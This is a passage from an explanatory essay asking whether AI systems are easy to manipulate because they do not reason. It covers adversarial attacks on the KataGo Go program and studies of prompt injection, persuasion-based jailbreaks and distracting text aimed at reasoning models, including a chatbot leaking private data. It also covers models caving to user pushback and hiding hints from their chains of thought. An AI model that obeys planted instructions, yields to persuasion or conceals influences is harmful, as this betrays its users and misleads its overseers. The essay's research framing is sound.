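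Pelrine followed roughly the same plan in each game: place a group for the program to surround, encircle the resulting ring, and secure the capture before the program defended. Meanwhile, Pelrine had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and the encirclement by move 122. The program resigned at move 210.

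Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine further games when it used 4,096. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program won much less often than Pelrine did, taking 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. However, it had never played either program before, and its search still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs by normal means.

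### KataGo's defence and the gift attack

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 with a mild form of adversarial training. Wu hand-picked positions from the attacker's games and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new kinds of rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

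Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated network. The attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. The defence helped somewhat, because the attacker now needed far more computing than before for each gain in its win rate.

Tseng and colleagues retrained a cyclic attacker, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. To look for a new attack, they also trained an attacker from a very early version of the original, before it had learned the ring strategy. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with what they call the gift attack.

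The gift attack depends on a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. KataGo has a single, nearly surrounded stone and adds another beside it. The attacker captures both by playing one stone. Normally KataGo could capture that stone immediately, but the rule forbids it here because the board would return to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. The attacker arranges the position so that its own dead group comes back to life as a result, and KataGo loses the game.

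KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained nothing. A human player avoids the problem by not adding the extra stone. More search helps KataGo much more here than against rings, because the damage follows within a few moves. The attack succeeds far less often above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo with a single visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack requires KataGo to search the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows, and a person can hardly control that.

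In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which forms larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The attacker's extra training took less than 1% of the computing used to train the network it beat. Pelrine copied this attack by hand against the December 2023 network and won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

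### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence used a small number of hand-picked positions, so more adversarial training might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and trained KataGo and the attacker in turn. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the current attacker, with 18% of its training games played against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker until it could beat the improved KataGo or had used up its share of computing.

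After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, as long as it used some search. But a new attacker trained against the final network still won 59% of games at 4,096 search visits and 42% at 65,536. The rings varied from round to round in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who could defend against one would almost certainly be able to defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

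The researchers also trained two attackers without access to the networks from the earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096, so the defence did help against attackers without that access. One of them used its own trick, leading KataGo to build part of the ring from pairs of stones with a gap between them, a shape that an opponent normally cannot cut. At the end, it threatened to cut one of these pairs. KataGo could have captured one of the many loose stones nearby, but it filled the gap to keep the pair connected. This used up one of the ring's last empty points, and the attacker captured the whole ring.

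Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them, which limited the number of rounds. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

### A different kind of network

The programs that people had beaten with the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. They trained it only on its own self-play games, so it could not learn habits from KataGo. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits and better than them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

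The original cyclic attacker, which had never played this program before, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the newer ones to carry out by hand.

The researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board that isolates the mistake. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to open the ring, it gave White 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the closed ring correctly.

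The table shows how well cyclic attacks worked against each network. The last column compares the computing used to develop the attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built from, with the computing used to train the network.

| Network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
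| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Hardened over nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 network was slightly more vulnerable to cyclic attacks than its row suggests. The attacker with the oblong rings, which the researchers trained against the May 2024 network, also beat the older one in 35% of games. The transformer's result is weaker evidence that a successful attack takes little computing, because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly and used far more computing for the attacker.

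None of these networks met the practical standards that Tseng and colleagues had set. An amateur could defend against every attack, and most of the attackers took far less compute to train than the networks they beat. The defended networks also needed more extra search to start beating the strongest attackers than to beat an ordinary copy of themselves.

Another team's hybrid of the two designs, also from 2024, handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. In May 2024 KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would have had to adapt their software. Their win rates therefore don't directly measure how vulnerable the Go engines of 2025 and 2026 are, and the 56% figure applies only to one KataGo network from May 2024.

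## The argument from missing reasoning to easy manipulation

The defeats of KataGo are the best-known evidence for a general argument that AI is easy to manipulate because it does not reason. In steps, the argument is:

1. Current AI systems do not reason about or understand what they deal with.
2. They therefore rely on patterns that usually go with the right answer.
3. An adversary can supply such a pattern without the thing it usually goes with.
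4. Current AI systems are therefore easy to manipulate.

Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, makes nearly all of this argument. The essay, first published in The New York Times in 2018, argues that programs' lack of understanding leaves them open to "unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". Some of the errors it describes are harmless. Mitchell's phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as a sentence about a bear-headed man, and a translation program mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen. Other errors can be caused deliberately. A few stickers can make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, because the system relies on shallow features of the picture.

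The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took up the argument after Kellin Pelrine's wins at Go. In *David beats Go-liath*, he writes that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood the game or partly relied on a mass of data without much depth. He has since said the same of language models. In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Marcus and Hamiel describe a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar, which they say happened because it didn't understand economics or its owner's interests.

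Marcus's argument about Go runs in the opposite direction from Mitchell's, because he infers from KataGo's defeat that the program lacked understanding. He may be right, but then the defeat isn't independent evidence that a lack of understanding makes programs easy to beat. Independent evidence would require another way to find out what KataGo didn't understand.

Bram Cohen's version is narrower, since he blames only the missing link between a Go program's calculation and its intuition.

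### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion below the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether a group survives a fight often depends on how many empty neighbouring points it has. A convolutional network can't count them all at once, because each layer passes information only between nearby points. Wu thinks the network learned to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one empty point of its own, it passes four to the west. This gives the right count for a row of stones or a group that branches without closing on itself.

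In a ring, the totals keep going round, so the same empty points are counted repeatedly. If a ring of 20 stones has only three empty points beside it, a stone that touches none of them has a count of six once the totals have gone all the way round in both directions, and twelve after a second lap. A group close to capture then looks as if it has plenty of room. To count correctly, the network would have to record which points it had already included, which takes up more of its capacity. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure for exploring connected paths and forget to mark the places already visited, so that it works only if the paths don't form a loop.

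Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring, the misjudgement usually disappeared, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. He had not found the running totals inside the network, but he said he was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

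As a second explanation, Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand. Even if the program lost all of those games because of its simple count, a correct count would improve its results by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training did little to favor one. This explains why the mistake survived millions of games, while Wu's account of the faulty count addresses why the program makes this particular mistake.

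Cohen offers a third explanation, about what happens during a game. A person who sees two groups racing to capture each other can count the empty points around each, see that one has eight and the other five, and revise their opinion of the whole board. A program that relies on search has to discover the same thing by trying moves. Eight points can be filled in 40,320 orders, although usually only the number of points matters. Cohen says current programs have no way to work out such a local fight and then use the result to correct their evaluation.

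Cohen's explanation fits the finding that KataGo improved only slowly even with enormous amounts of search. But it can't explain why KataGo has trouble with rings in particular. If the link is missing, it is also missing in ordinary capturing races, which KataGo handles very well. Cohen explains why search fails to correct a bad evaluation, but not why the evaluation was bad.

### What the failed defences rule out

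The attempts to fix KataGo suggest that the rarity of rings in its training was at most part of the problem. Two months after Wu added ring positions to the training, KataGo's evaluation of many of them had changed dramatically. Even after Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, though, it still lost to new variations. Rarity may have allowed the mistake to form, but training on more rings did not teach KataGo the general rule, at least not with the variety of rings that these attackers produced.

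Each hardened network went on beating all the earlier attackers, so it was building up its defenses against rings, but it never learned a principle general enough to beat the next attacker. One participant in the online discussion had predicted a different failure, in which a network that can't represent rings in general might learn to defend against them in one corner of the board, forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and repeat the cycle forever.

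The transformer program's losses rule out convolution as the root cause. The faulty count could still be the cause, since counting without keeping a record of what has been counted may be simpler in any kind of network. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

The transformer program also had an unrelated weakness. Ryan Li, a professional, beat it in a game that began with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that earlier Go programs had also played badly. KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on positions that people had constructed. The transformer had not trained on them, and the weakness reappeared, according to the research team's page *Vision transformer*. Two weaknesses of older programs therefore recurred in a program with a different design but the same kind of self-play, which points to the training method as a likely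 cause. However, one professional game is weak evidence for the second weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, which would test this explanation directly. None of the three defences included the link that Cohen wants, so his proposal remains untested.

The first premise of the general argument is partly wrong about KataGo, which does reason in the weak sense when it searches. But KataGo did not understand when a ring is in danger, and the rest of the argument describes the attack well. KataGo's evaluation relied on signs that usually accompany safety, and the attacker produced those signs in a position that was not safe. The attacker exploited this misunderstanding, and KataGo's reasoning was too weak to correct it.

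### Patterns that really do predict the answer

Mitchell's phrase "shallow features" suggests that a system that understood its subject would not rely on such features. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) cast doubt on this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image classifiers use details that people can't see but that do help predict what a picture shows. These details are fragile, because a tiny change to the picture can add or remove them.

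In their main experiment, they trained a network on pictures with labels that looked wrong. For example, they would slightly alter a photograph of a cat so that an existing classifier labeled it a dog, then file it under "dog". They trained a new network only on pictures like this. Yet it labeled ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly far more often than chance. It could have learned to do this only if the alterations contained information that is also present in pictures of real dogs.

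*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the experiment, reports that research groups that were sceptical at first later replicated and extended the result. It also asks whether such details are real features of the world or artefacts, which the experiment does not settle. But a classifier that uses them is using evidence well. A bank clerk who accepts a signature does something similar. Signatures usually do go with the customer's consent, but a forger can supply one without it, and being fooled this way doesn't show that the clerk can't reason.

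This weakens the inference from a lack of understanding to reliance on patterns. Developers train classifiers to be right as often as possible on ordinary pictures. A perfect reasoner with the same aim would also use the fragile details, unless they expected someone to tamper with the pictures. Wu's faulty count is comparable because, by his figures, it works in more than 99.9% of games.

Other researchers give a different account of why small changes have such large effects. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that networks store more features than they have dimensions to keep them separate. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. Usually this interference is small. But if an attacker activates *m* features by amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and they overlap with a target feature by ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the target's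 activation rises by

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ.

If a hundred features are each activated by 0.1 and each overlap with the target by 0.1, each one raises the target by only 0.01, but together they raise it by 1.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training made them pack in fewer. In a real image classifier, they found only indirect evidence that adversarial training reduces the packing, and they could not show that less packing makes the classifier more robust. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed explanation of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. In its experiments, adversarial training makes networks drop the fragile features, so they have fewer features to store and less interference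 between them. In both accounts, the weakness comes from fitting as much useful information as possible into a network, not from a lack of reasoning. This may be why robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### A poker program that never reasons

Some systems that don't reason are hard to manipulate, so a lack of reasoning isn't enough to make a system easy to manipulate. The simplest example is a chess endgame table. A more impressive one comes from poker, where players bluff and can't see each other's cards.

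*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ points at which a player must decide. For each one, the program, Cepheus, stores the probabilities with which it should fold, call or raise, and it uses them to pick an action at random.

To compute the strategy, the team had the program play against itself and record its regret for each action. The regret for an action at a decision point is roughly how much more the program would have won by always choosing that action there. The program then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret. If the regrets are +3 for raising, +1 for calling and −4 for folding, the program raises 75% of the time and calls 25% of the time. The team's version also resets every negative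 regret to zero, so that the program uses an action again as soon as it starts to look useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and needed 10.9 terabytes of storage.

The strategy's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of the stakes) per game. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) illustrate how little this is with a player who uses the best possible counter-strategy without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After about 61 million hands, that player would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

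Older poker programs also used strategies computed in advance, but for simplified versions of the game. The table shows how much some of them lost per game, in thousandths of a big blind.

| Program | Against Cepheus | Against the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

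None of these programs reasons while it plays, so missing reasoning can't explain why their exploitability differs by a factor of more than 400. They differed in how accurately their stored strategies fitted the real game.

A defender of the argument could reply that the computer reasoned beforehand, during those 68.5 days. That is fair, but it changes the first premise, which was about what a system does when it faces the adversary. A better reply is that Cepheus does not need patterns that merely tend to be right, because its table covers every situation that can arise. Nobody can build such a table for Go, let alone for conversation or web browsing. A system in those settings has to extend what it learned to new cases, and an adversary can look for the cases where this goes wrong. So a system that does not reason need not rely on patterns, but Cepheus is weak evidence about systems that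 face too many situations to list in a table.

### People whom trained adversaries can steer

People reason, so we can use them to test whether reasoning prevents manipulation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) attacked people much as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. They trained a network to imitate people's choices in a simple task, then trained an adversary against that network, which allowed far more practice than volunteers could have provided. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people.

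In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, although the equal rewards might suggest 50%. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target. Once the player had settled on it, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen.

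A second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The only thing the adversary could change was when the rare shapes appeared. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could hand over any part of it. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant handed over and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings typically repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 partners than a player who repaid at random.

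The trust game is the clearest case of manipulation, because people lost money by trusting a partner that had earned their trust in order to exploit it. The squares task is a weaker case, because someone who sees one square give a reward often and the other hardly ever is drawing a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, and may not lose much by it. The participants also earned only 40 cents plus small bonuses, so they may not have thought hard. Still, the experiments show that the ability to reason is not enough to protect someone, and that good inferences can even help an adversary who controls the evidence.

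Altered pictures also affect people, though only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), pictures altered to mislead networks biased people who saw them under time pressure, and the bias was significant only when they answered quickly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, for example of an omelette. They had altered one copy to push networks toward the label "cat" and the other toward "truck", and they asked people which copy looked more like a cat.

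When the researchers altered pictures by at most two steps on a 255-step brightness scale, the 389 participants chose the answer that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more, but participants still made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical of earlier findings that people and networks agree on such pictures, and suggests that the agreement may depend on which answers the experimenters offer.

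The gap between 52% and 85.3% is a good reason to think that human vision is much harder to mislead. Veerabadran and colleagues, who don't attribute the gap to reasoning, point out that people see a richer world than a collection of photographs, use their eyes for many purposes, represent objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the visual system that ordinary classifiers lack. Giving networks some of these advantages has made them more robust. Most people recognise a cat without deliberate thought, so their resistance to being misled seems to come mainly from better perception.

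### Learning from a defeat

One objection is that people eventually notice that something is wrong. A Go player who lost a ring of stones would watch for the trick in the next game, while KataGo fell for it a thousand times. This difference is important, but much of it comes from how the experiments worked. KataGo did not learn between games, so each game was like playing a new person who had never heard of the trick. Confidence tricksters also rely on new victims, and Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversaries on people who had not faced them before.

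A program that learned from each defeat could stop losing in the same way without reasoning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while attackers are still looking for a weakness. But an adversary can also exploit learning. The adversary in the game with two squares succeeded because people learned from the rewards it let them see.

Memory is only part of the difference, though, since even a novice beat the cyclic attacker without having to lose to it first. Tseng and colleagues note that anyone can easily explain the defence to a beginner, who can then apply it to rings of any size. The hardened versions of KataGo also learned, but unlike the beginner, they did not learn why the defence works. This difference could be tested by giving a program a few examples of one kind of ring and measuring how well it handles other kinds.

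### The version that survives

The original argument makes missing reasoning the cause of easy manipulation. Cepheus does not reason and is almost impossible to exploit, while people reason and are exploitable. A more defensible argument starts from what a system has learned:

1. A system that can't store the right answer for every situation has to use rules that extend beyond its training or experience.
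2. Some of these rules work in familiar situations but fail in others, because the system has not grasped what makes the answer right.
3. If an adversary can find and create those other situations cheaply, and the system has no check that catches the error in time, the adversary can make it fail reliably.

Mitchell and Marcus are right that gaps in understanding can be openings for an attacker. The chess networks that made more illegal moves as an attacker led them into unfamiliar positions are another example. Cohen is right that being good at calculation doesn't help if the calculation can't correct the judgement. This version of the argument keeps both points but applies to particular weaknesses, and how easy manipulation is depends on the resources needed to find and use them. The cyclic attack took fairly few resources to find and was easy for a strong amateur to use.

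In this version of the argument, reasoning is one possible check on a first impression, and its value depends on what it relies on. KataGo's search relies on the same network whose evaluation of the ring was wrong. A person can count the empty points around the ring, which doesn't depend on their first impression and can show them that it was wrong.

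## Whether reasoning models are harder to manipulate

If AI systems are easy to manipulate because they do not reason, then a system that reasons more should be harder to manipulate. In Go this was only partly true, because KataGo still lost most of its games to the cyclic attack even when it used ten million visits per move. Language models allow another test, because a developer can make a reasoning model write a longer or shorter chain of thought before it answers without changing its weights. If an attack succeeds less often when the chain of thought is longer, the extra reasoning is the likely cause. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a weaker test, because the two usually differ in other ways, including how much their developers trained them to resist attacks.

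### Longer reasoning under attack

OpenAI ran this test on its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) only had the models reason for longer. They did not train the models to withstand the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

In the simplest tests, the model received a mathematics problem and a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker could write almost anything in that passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7. Stronger attacks, such as those allowed longer passages, succeeded more often, but at any fixed strength the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

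A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. An attack meant to make the model give seven times the correct answer failed when the model hardly reasoned at all, worked when it reasoned somewhat more, and failed again when it reasoned a great deal. The researchers think that at the lowest level of reasoning the model lacked the computation to comply, since it had to solve the problem before it could multiply the answer by 7. An attack can therefore depend on the target model's ability to reason, as Renzo's account of manipulation would suggest.

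The results were similar when the model had to find a fact on a web page where the researchers had added misleading instructions. With enough reasoning, the attacks stopped working in most settings. Longer reasoning also made a version of o1 more accurate on pictures that had been altered to fool a different model, Google's Bard. Nie and colleagues attacked newer models and found no reliable benefit from longer reasoning.

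The most powerful attacker in the study could directly adjust some of the numbers that the network receives in place of words, which ordinary users cannot do. Even against this attacker, longer reasoning helped in nearly every task, but an attacker who could adjust enough of these numbers without limit succeeded almost every time.

Reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that sought information the model should withhold. The attacker could revise its request after each failure, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much of the information had both harmless and harmful uses, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but cannot remove the loopholes from a vague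 one. But longer reasoning did help with such requests when the researchers used a fixed set of 35 known attacks, so the attacker's ability to adapt probably mattered too.

An attacker can also try to control how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to mislead. The attack worked less well on o1-preview, and a monitoring program could watch for unusually short chains of thought. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often when the chain was among the longest 5% than when it was of medium length. The researchers suspect that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. But the extra length may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack could produce both a long chain and a wrong answer.

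### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They set the chain of thought to lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer immediately if it reached the limit and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

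The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions that researchers had planted in its data when it reasoned for 100 tokens, and about 75% when it reasoned for 16,000. It also got better at protecting a secret from users who tried to extract it, succeeding about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length tested.

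Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their instructions, which explicitly told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. A longer chain of thought gave the models more opportunity to identify that this rule applied. Their results fit the comparison with a judge, since reasoning helped when the models had a clear rule to apply.

The researchers then counted a failure whenever forbidden material appeared anywhere in the chain of thought, even if the final answer was fine. By this standard longer reasoning made the models worse. One model's resistance to stray instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The reason is partly arithmetical. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden material, then the probability that some appears within *L* tokens is at least

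1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With *p* at one in ten thousand, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

A longer chain gives more opportunities for such a slip, so this way of counting was almost bound to favour short chains. How much a slip matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in a visible chain of thought has already leaked, but an attacker's instruction does no harm if the model considers it and doesn't follow it. The leading companies hide the chain of thought, which removes some of the danger. However, many models can now use tools while they are still reasoning, and if one sends an email halfway through its chain of thought, it can't undo that by reasoning better later.

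*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. In the paper's experiments, extra computation added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training, and differences in model size did not account for this. Reasoning therefore makes good training more effective but can't replace it. Similarly, after its nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could reliably beat the attackers it had faced in training as long as it used some search.

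### Irrelevant sentences

Some attacks contain no instructions. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant text to mathematics problems. Anyone who understood a problem could ignore the additions. The team used an automated system, CatAttack, to find distracting text that worked on DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, and then tried that text on stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

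The title comes from one of these additions, a remark that cats sleep most of their lives. The Decoder reports that a single ordinary sentence could triple a reasoning model's error rate. Even then, a model that normally gets 2% of problems wrong would still get 94% right. But the same text worked on many different problems and on models the team had not used to find it, so an attacker would not need to know the question in advance or have access to the target model.

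These results show that reasoning models can be distracted, but not whether reasoning makes distraction less likely. *DAGGER* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on Bengali word problems with added distractions. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy (from 53.7% to 13.0%). The reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and wrote about five times as much text.

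This supports the prediction, with two reservations. The reasoning models differed from the others in more than their reasoning, and the size of a model's loss depends on its accuracy without distractions. One ordinary model lost only 3.2 points on one set of problems, probably because it had solved just 26.4% of them without distractions. The most harmful distractions added numbers about things related to the problem's subject, so models often failed to work out which numbers belonged to the question. A step that checks what each number refers to might correct that mistake, though more arithmetic does not.

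### Giving in to disagreement

A user may also get a model to abandon a correct answer just by disagreeing with it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) challenged ten language models' answers to classification questions. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate. All ten predated the first reasoning models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong et al., 2025) challenged models over several turns and found that larger models and models trained to reason were generally better at holding their position, though they still gave in at times.

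Changing one's mind after an objection is not always irrational, because an objection is some evidence of a mistake. Suppose that a model is 90% sure of its answer, and that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The odds that the answer is right were 9 to 1, and the objection divides them by four:

9 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25

The model should now be about 69% sure, and should keep its answer. If a second, independent user objected, the odds would fall to about 0.56 to 1, or 36%, and the model should have serious doubts. But if the first user just repeats the objection, that adds no evidence, and the model should remain 69% sure. A model that loses confidence with every repetition is counting the same evidence repeatedly, much as KataGo apparently counted the same empty points repeatedly around a ring. Nobody has shown that language models give in for this reason. They may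 also give in because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a model that agrees with them.

### Cialdini's principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini identified seven principles by which people influence one another. For instance, people tend to defer to authority, stay consistent with their earlier commitments, and favour members of their own group. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tested whether the principles also work on GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. They made requests that the model was supposed to refuse, some using one of the principles and some not. The model complied with 72.0% of the requests that used a principle and 33.3% of those that did not.

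In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), the team then ran a stricter experiment on three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They paired each message that used a persuasion principle with a control message of similar length and tone that didn't. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied at least partly 35.3% of the time with the control messages and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones. Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%, while appeals to liking raised it only from 19% to 26%.

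The increase of 16 points is much smaller than the earlier one of almost 39, which fits the prediction. But the earlier experiment also used a smaller model and included a milder request, to insult the user. The team ran the newer models only with reasoning switched on, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from reasoning. The chains of thought do contain some direct evidence that reasoning can help, such as the line "the user is trying to butter me up".

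Meincke and colleagues suggest that the weakness lies in patterns the models learned from human writing rather than in their explicit reasoning. In that writing, people often defer to experts and do favours for friends. Developers then reward models for being polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the same habits. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only how often models complied, not how they reached their decisions.

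Being open to persuasion is poor evidence that a system cannot reason. People can reason, and psychologists discovered these principles of persuasion by studying them. Deferring to a doctor is also often sensible. A pharmacist can phone the surgery to check that a caller is a doctor, but a language model often has no way to check who is typing. A model deceived by someone posing as a doctor may be reasoning well with the limited information it has.

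Flattery is harder to excuse, because a compliment is not evidence that a request is safe. If a compliment changes the model's answer, the model's judgement is flawed, because something other than reasons has influenced it. The model may still reason about the rest of the question, as a flattered person does. But a longer chain of thought may not expose the flaw, because a model can't check an influence that it never writes down, and models that follow a hint in a multiple-choice question often don't mention the hint in their chains of thought.

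### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

Prompt injection manipulates a model without this kind of persuasion. Someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, to make the model serve them instead of its user. The main targets are agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web, editing files or sending email. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Zaremba and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which the security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack could make Slack's AI assistant leak data from private channels.

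The difficulty arises because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach a language model as one stream of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing guarantees that the model will do so. It has to learn to distinguish instructions from data, and it can get this wrong.

Database programmers once had a similar problem when visitors to a website typed commands into boxes meant for names. They solved it by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. This solution is hard to apply to language models, partly because users often want them to act on what they read. Someone who asks an agent to install a program may want it to follow the instructions in an online guide, but not an instruction in the same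 guide to send their passwords to a stranger. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow.

Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to tell data from instructions as a condition for safe behaviour that their experiments did not address. Longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules to unusual cases. But if the model has already mistaken a stranger's text for its user's instruction, good reasoning may only help it carry out the stranger's plan.

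### Success rates in 2026

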